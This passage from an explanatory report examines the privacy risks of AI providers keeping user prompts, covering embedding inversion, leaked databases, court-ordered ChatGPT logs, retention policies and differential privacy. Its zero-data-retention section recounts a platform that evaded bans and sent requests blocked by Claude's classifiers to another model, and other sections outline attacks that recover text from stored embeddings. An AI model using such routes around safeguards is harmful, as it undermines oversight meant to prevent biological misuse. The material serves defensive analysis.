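Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that governments should demand more openness from AI companies before they demand more reports to police. 정 points out that in South Korea, a provider that stays silent may have to answer for negligence, while one that hands over conversations may have to prove that the danger was urgent enough to override data protection law. Human review may even increase a provider's liability, because a court could hold a company that examined a threat more responsible than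 one that never looked.

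## Privacy: what stored inputs expose, and how to monitor with less

The Brazilian investigators could read the farmer's messages to ChatGPT because OpenAI still had them. A rate limit needs only a count, but stateful detection, appeals and investigations need some record of what people sent. A thief, a court or a curious employee can use that record for other purposes.

### What people reveal in their inputs

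People ask chatbots about symptoms, debts, divorces and trouble at work, often in more detail than they would type into a search engine. They also paste in whole documents, such as contracts, which contain the other party's secrets as well as the user's, and source code, which may contain passwords. Anthropic found names, email addresses and company data in the requests that Chinese companies had relayed to Claude without their customers' knowledge.

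Uploads often concern people who don't use the service. The councillor in the fake bribe image never opened an account with the image editor or accepted its privacy policy, and she had no way of knowing that it held her photograph. A voice sample may include a second speaker, and a holiday picture may show a stranger's child. If a picture leaks, the people in it can't change their faces the way they would change a leaked password.

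### Embeddings and hashes are not anonymous

A provider that deletes the text of each prompt and keeps only its embedding can still expose what users wrote. An embedding is a list of numbers that people can't read, but it preserves much of the prompt's meaning, and a program can learn to turn it back into text, which is called embedding inversion.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained one network to guess the text behind an embedding and another to improve the guess, by comparing the guess's own embedding with the target. They allowed up to five corrections and then counted exact matches, ignoring capital letters and stray spaces. Each figure is a percentage of 800 texts, all between 60 and 80 characters long:

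| Kind of text | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | Mistral's mistral-embed | GTR-base, an older open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General prompts | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| General prompts, reworded | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The health prompts may have been easiest because many begin with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". Elaasar and Lopes didn't run the attack without the embedding, so the results don't separate what the network recovered from the embedding from what it could have predicted about typical prompts. The texts were only about a sentence long. Many of the failed attempts still came close to the original wording, but the study didn't measure how often they recovered a name or a number.

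The attack takes fairly little compute. Training it for the OpenAI encoder took about 62 hours on five graphics cards. The attacker must also be able to send text to the same encoder, which anyone can do with a commercial one. A private encoder therefore gives some protection, unless the attacker steals it along with the embeddings.

Adding random noise to stored embeddings protects them less than it seems. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack that removes much of the noise before reconstructing the text. On noisy embeddings, it scored about 154% higher than the earlier method on BLEU, a measure of shared wording. Noise had already weakened the earlier method, so this relative gain doesn't show how much of the text the attack recovered.

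A thief who suspects that a particular photograph was submitted can check without inverting any embeddings, by computing the embedding of a copy and looking for a close match in the stolen store. Hashed phone numbers are as easy to guess as hashed email addresses, unless the provider mixes in a secret key. There are only about a billion possible British mobile numbers, and a modern graphics card can hash them all in about a second.

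### Databases left open

Many leaks don't require a skilled attacker. In January 2025 Wiz, a cloud security company, looked for weaknesses in DeepSeek's public systems and within minutes found a database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. One table held more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January, including secret keys and chats in plain text. Anyone who opened the database could also control it, so an intruder might have changed or deleted entries. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz reported it. Crouse (2025), in *DeepSeek Locked Down Public Database Access That Exposed Chat History*, dates the announcement to 29 January.

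A leak from an image service exposed people who may never have used it. Fowler (2025), in *Popular AI Generator Exposed Over One Million Images*, found 1,099,985 images and videos stored without a password or encryption. They came from MagicEdit, an app that made adult pictures and swapped faces. Nearly all the files in a limited sample were pornographic, and some seemed to show very young people. Others looked like unaltered photographs of real people, which users may have uploaded as source material.

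MagicEdit's privacy policy had promised not to save images of real users' faces to the cloud. Fowler could not determine whether the company or a contractor managed the database, how long it had been open, or who else had found it. The company restricted access after he reported it.

Other image services have made the same mistake. The Daily Dot describes another open database Fowler found, which held 93,485 images from the South Korean company GenNomis and the prompts behind them. A prompt can contain the victim's name and the user's request, which the image alone may not reveal. TechRadar's *Top Android AI photo and video editor* reports that another app exposed 8.27 million files, including about 2 million private photos and videos belonging to users.

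### The court orders on ChatGPT logs

A court can order a company to hand over even a well-protected log. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and want to see ChatGPT's responses to users. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. According to OpenAI, this duty ended for new chats on 26 September 2025 and never covered its business and university products or developers with zero data retention.

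*OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that the publishers then asked for 120 million of the logs and accepted OpenAI's counter-offer of 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search that sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' works. Wang rejected this and on 7 November ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample. On 2 December she refused to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026.

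Wang reasoned that chats containing none of the publishers' text still matter because they help show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the original articles. Stein called users' privacy interests "sincere" but thought three safeguards were enough: the small size of the sample, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order on evidence in the case. He also noted that users had given OpenAI their messages voluntarily, unlike people whose phones are tapped.

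The sample's share of OpenAI's logs is unclear. Lee puts it at 0.5%, which would mean 4 billion logs in total, but also says the total is in the tens of billions.

Removing names doesn't always hide a person. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches with code numbers in place of names, and New York Times reporters identified one woman from her searches. A long chat about someone's job, town and illness may be at least as revealing. The ChatGPT logs are better protected than AOL's were, because they are not public and the protective order restricts their use.

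OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says the company has complied with the order. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang issued another order in March 2026, requiring OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it began to filter out copied articles and books.

The publishers have since asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting chats, among other things (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). On 14 August, OpenAI denied violating a preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The judge had not ruled by then. If she agrees with the publishers, OpenAI may be unable to use the 20 million chats in its own defence. A company in this position can face complaints from its users for keeping their chats and from its opponents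 for deleting them.

### How a shared query store can reveal what others sent

An outsider can sometimes learn about stored inputs without getting into the store. For example, the detector Blacklight compares each picture with all users' earlier pictures and rejects near-copies. If it rejects a photograph that a user is uploading for the first time, somebody else has probably sent it already.

Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, tested this on Blacklight's method with 2,000 small pictures, half of which they had already sent to the service. From the refusals alone, they correctly identified all 2,000 as sent or not sent. Blacklight's one-way hashes and secret number don't prevent this, because the service makes the comparison itself and reveals the result by refusing.

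The test can only confirm a guess, since the person running it must already have the picture or something very close to it. Confirming a guess can still do harm. An abusive husband could find out whether his wife had sent a chatbot a photograph of her injuries, or a company could check whether a journalist had uploaded its leaked report.

A separate store for each account closes this gap but lets an attacker escape detection by switching accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that a random threshold on the number of similar requests might help, though they didn't test it. A provider could also answer normally and send the match to a reviewer, so the person asking sees no difference, but an attacker would then get an answer too.

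Stored text poses the same problem as stored pictures. Some proposed detectors of AI-written text record everything a model writes, so that a teacher can check whether an essay came from it. Anyone who can use such a detector can also check whether the model gave a particular answer to somebody else.

### What the GDPR asks of a provider

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person. A coded log still counts as personal data for a provider that holds the list linking codes to customers. The law sets no number of days for which a company may keep a prompt, but several of its rules bear on the question:

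| Article | Rule | What it means for stored inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Collect no more than the purpose needs, and keep it no longer | A provider must be able to justify each field and each month |
| 6 | Have a legal basis | Security can be a legitimate interest, if users' interests don't outweigh it |
| 9 | Meet stricter conditions for health data and for biometric data used to identify people | Prompts about illness and stored faceprints need extra justification |
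| 17 | Erase data on request in many cases | A provider may refuse where it needs the data for a legal claim or another law requires it |
| 18 | Restrict the use of data on request in some cases | A person can ask the provider to hold data that they need for a legal claim |

In the councillor's case these rights conflict. The user who faked the bribe might ask the provider to erase the request, while the councillor needs it as evidence and can ask the provider to keep the data about her. Other laws can also set a minimum retention period, such as the six months the AI Act will require for logs from high-risk systems.

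The security case for keeping inputs is that some misuse becomes visible only when someone looks back. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm as well as good. A provider that deleted every input after a day could not have done that review.

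The review also shows why people may object to such a store. Anthropic examined the unpublished work of scientists it doesn't accuse of intending harm. It says AI companies will continue to see threats that even governments can't. Those companies also see a great deal of innocent research.

### How long providers keep inputs

The periods below come from the companies' published terms as they stood in late 2025, and providers revise them often.

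| Service | Ordinary inputs | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, developer interface | Up to 30 days, to check for abuse | Longer if the law requires it |
| ChatGPT, personal accounts | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Longer for legal or security reasons |
| Claude, personal accounts | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; up to five years if the user allows training | Two years for flagged chats, and seven for the classifiers' scores |
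| Google, Gemini developer interface | 55 days, to check for abuse | Longer if the law requires it |
| Google, Gemini app | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting | Up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen |

The figures for the apps and the developer interfaces aren't directly comparable. An app keeps chats partly so that users can return to them, and many people never delete any. Developer interfaces have no such chat history, so the provider keeps requests mainly for its own purposes.

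### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the provider doesn't keep a customer's inputs and outputs after answering. A hospital or law firm may insist on it, because text the provider has deleted can't leak from its servers, be handed to a court or be read by a curious employee. The 2025 preservation order, for example, did not cover developers who had this protection.

A zero data retention arrangement binds only the provider. A developer that has one may still store its own users' conversations, and those users may wrongly assume that nobody has a copy. Some of the exchanges with Claude that SenseTime bought came from apps and resellers that had kept them.

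Anthropic's September report gives a case against zero data retention. In May 2026, one of the company's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Investigators connected the request to a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and, according to Anthropic, used a zero data retention service "to hide content".

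Anthropic banned the accounts it had connected to the platform, but the operator regained access within days. The platform's users also continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention. Anthropic concludes that safe access to its models for advanced biology requires checking who the user is and retaining at least some data.

A provider can still check each request under zero data retention. The platform's developers treated Claude's refusals as a nuisance to their customers and built a way to send blocked requests to another company's model, so the classifiers were evidently still blocking requests. But the provider can no longer connect one request with others or run a better filter on old traffic. Anthropic may have learned much of what it knows from the developers' own accounts, which were outside the protected channel.

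This is one case, and Anthropic gives no figure for how many customers abuse zero data retention. The case is a better reason to check more closely who receives it, and perhaps to exclude the riskiest subjects from it, than to end it for hospitals. A provider can also delete the text but keep the classifier's verdict, so that a series of blocked requests from one customer would still be visible.

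### Short retention, with longer holds for flagged inputs

A common compromise is to delete most inputs quickly and keep the flagged ones. How well it works depends on what the filters flag. Nobody flagged the request for the fake bribe, so if the provider deleted unflagged inputs after 30 days, it could still find the request if the councillor complained after three weeks, but not after five.

The held inputs are also mostly harmless when misuse is rare. In the earlier example of 10 million requests a day, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% raised 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones a day. If the provider keeps every flagged request for two years, it will hold about 66,000 malicious requests and 7.3 million harmless ones. The harmless ones probably include many of the most sensitive requests, such as a nurse's question about an overdose. The provider would hold considerably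 fewer requests if a person or an automated system reviewed each flag within a few days and released the false alarms from the hold.

Short retention makes slow campaigns harder to find. The group detector that Khilar tested compares each week with the four weeks before it, so it needs 35 days of traffic, slightly more than many providers keep. It also needs scores from at least eight earlier weeks to set its threshold.

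A provider can keep most of that history without keeping anyone's text. It can save each week's score and a statistical summary of all the embeddings, then delete the individual records. But it couldn't then run a new detector on an old week's records, or read the prompts of a group it came to suspect months later.

### Destroying a key instead of every copy

Deleting a record is hard because copies remain in backups and on other machines. With cryptographic erasure, the provider encrypts each record with a different key, stores the keys separately from the records, and erases a record by destroying its key. If a 2-megabyte photograph exists in five backups, destroying its 32-byte key makes all five copies unreadable.

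The method also suits tamper-evident logs, because destroying a key leaves the hash chain intact as long as the chain covers the encrypted record.

Using a separate key for each stored input gives the provider finer control than using one key for each account. The provider can let ordinary requests expire after 30 days while keeping the keys to flagged ones, or erase a single photograph if the person in it asks.

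Deleting the key doesn't erase the content if a copy of the key survives or if someone saved the content in readable form. An embedding computed before encryption and a reviewer's notes both keep at least part of the content, so the provider has to erase them too. After that, it can no longer investigate the request, and it can't recover data deleted because of a mistake in the deletion schedule.

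### Limiting and logging who looks

Access controls restrict who can read the stored inputs but don't remove them. A provider might require reviewers to give a reason for access, show them only the flagged conversation, and hide the customer's identity until a second person approves. Each time a reviewer views a conversation, the system adds an entry to the audit log.

Under this arrangement, automated detectors can still scan everything, but investigators can no longer browse and come across misuse that no detector flagged. A reviewer who sees only one conversation may also miss a project spread across twenty of them.

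These controls protect against employees more than against outsiders. They don't stop a court order, and they do little if someone can reach the storage directly, as with DeepSeek's open database. Logging who viewed the inputs is useful only if somebody checks those entries.

### Clusters with a minimum size

Staff can learn a good deal about how people use a model without reading any conversation. Anthropic described a system for this, called Clio, in December 2024. It works in stages:

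1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details.
2. The system computes an embedding of each summary and groups similar ones.
3. A language model gives each group a title and a short description, again without private details.
4. The system drops any group with too few accounts or conversations, and a language model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

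An analyst might see that 4,000 people asked for help with job applications, but not who they were or what they wrote.

Anthropic tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics it knew. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This shows that the summaries keep enough information to describe general use. The 94% figure doesn't measure the share of misuse that Clio would detect, and misuse is much rarer than most of those topics.

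The minimum group size that hides a lone patient also hides a lone attacker, because if a group needs 20 accounts to appear, one person planning a poisoning will never appear as a group. A large campaign may be easier to see. Anthropic says Clio helped it find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce search engine spam, although individual conversations might have looked harmless. Moonshot's relay had more than 5,000 accounts, enough for any reasonable minimum, but its customers asked about ordinary things and would probably have been scattered across hundreds of ordinary groups.

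For safety investigations, Anthropic lets a small number of authorised employees trace a group back to its accounts, so privacy in those investigations depends on access controls.

A minimum group size also doesn't guarantee privacy. Suppose a company's weekly report counts 40 employees who asked a chatbot about cancer treatment, and 41 the next week, after one person has joined the company. Both counts are well above the minimum of 20, but a colleague who knows that nothing else changed can work out that the newcomer asked about cancer treatment.

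### Differential privacy

Differential privacy prevents this kind of inference by adding random noise to each published result. Let *D* be the data from all accounts, and *D*′ the same data without one account. A calculation *M* is *ε*-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

P( *M*(*D*) in *S* ) ≤ *e*^*ε* × P( *M*(*D*′) in *S* )

and the same holds with *D* and *D*′ exchanged. With *ε* = 0.5 the factor is 1.65, so including or leaving out any one person can make no result more than 1.65 times as likely. A smaller *ε* gives more privacy.

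A provider might want to know how many accounts asked about a certain toxin this week. One account can change the count by at most 1, so the provider can add noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero, and set its scale to 1/*ε*. If *ε* is 0.5, the scale is 2. If the true count is 40, the program might draw +3 and report 43. The noise will be within 6 of zero 95% of the time. If the provider counted requests instead, and one account could send up to 100, the scale would have to be 100 times as large.

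The definition also limits detection. Suppose an alarm goes off in 1% of harmless weeks. If one malicious account joins the traffic, the chance of an alarm can rise to at most 1.65%, however clever the test is. For *k* accounts the limit is *e*^(*kε*) times the false-positive rate:

| Malicious accounts | Highest possible detection rate, with *ε* = 0.5 and 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% |
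| 2 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 or more | No limit from this formula |

A campaign of 50 accounts that all asked about the toxin would raise the count from 40 to 90, which the noise couldn't hide. The provider would learn that something had happened, but not which accounts to investigate.

When a provider publishes many noisy counts, those for rare subjects are the least reliable. Suppose it counts each account under one main subject, and 10,000 subjects have no accounts at all. With the same noise, about 34 of them would appear to have more than 10 accounts. To expect only one empty subject among the counts it keeps, the provider would have to ignore any count below about 17.

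The privacy loss also adds up across reports. Fifty-two weekly reports with *ε* = 0.5 have a combined *ε* of 26 in the simplest accounting, which gives almost no privacy guarantee to someone who appears in all of them. To keep the year's total at 0.5, the provider would need noise with a scale of 104 each week. The weekly error could then reach 300, which would hide the campaign of 50 accounts.

The guarantee covers only the calculation that adds the noise, and other parts of the system can undermine it. Debenedetti and colleagues trained an image classifier with a stated *ε* of 1, after a filter had removed near-duplicates from the training pictures. The training noise was meant to hide a single picture, but one picture could determine whether the filter kept or removed 256 others, so the noise was far too weak. Their attack showed that the *ε* of the whole system was at least 7.5, which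 raises the factor in the definition from about 2.7 to at least 1,800.

The same could happen if a provider filtered its traffic with an anomaly detector and published noisy counts of the rest. Debenedetti and colleagues consider differential privacy for systems with such filters an open problem.
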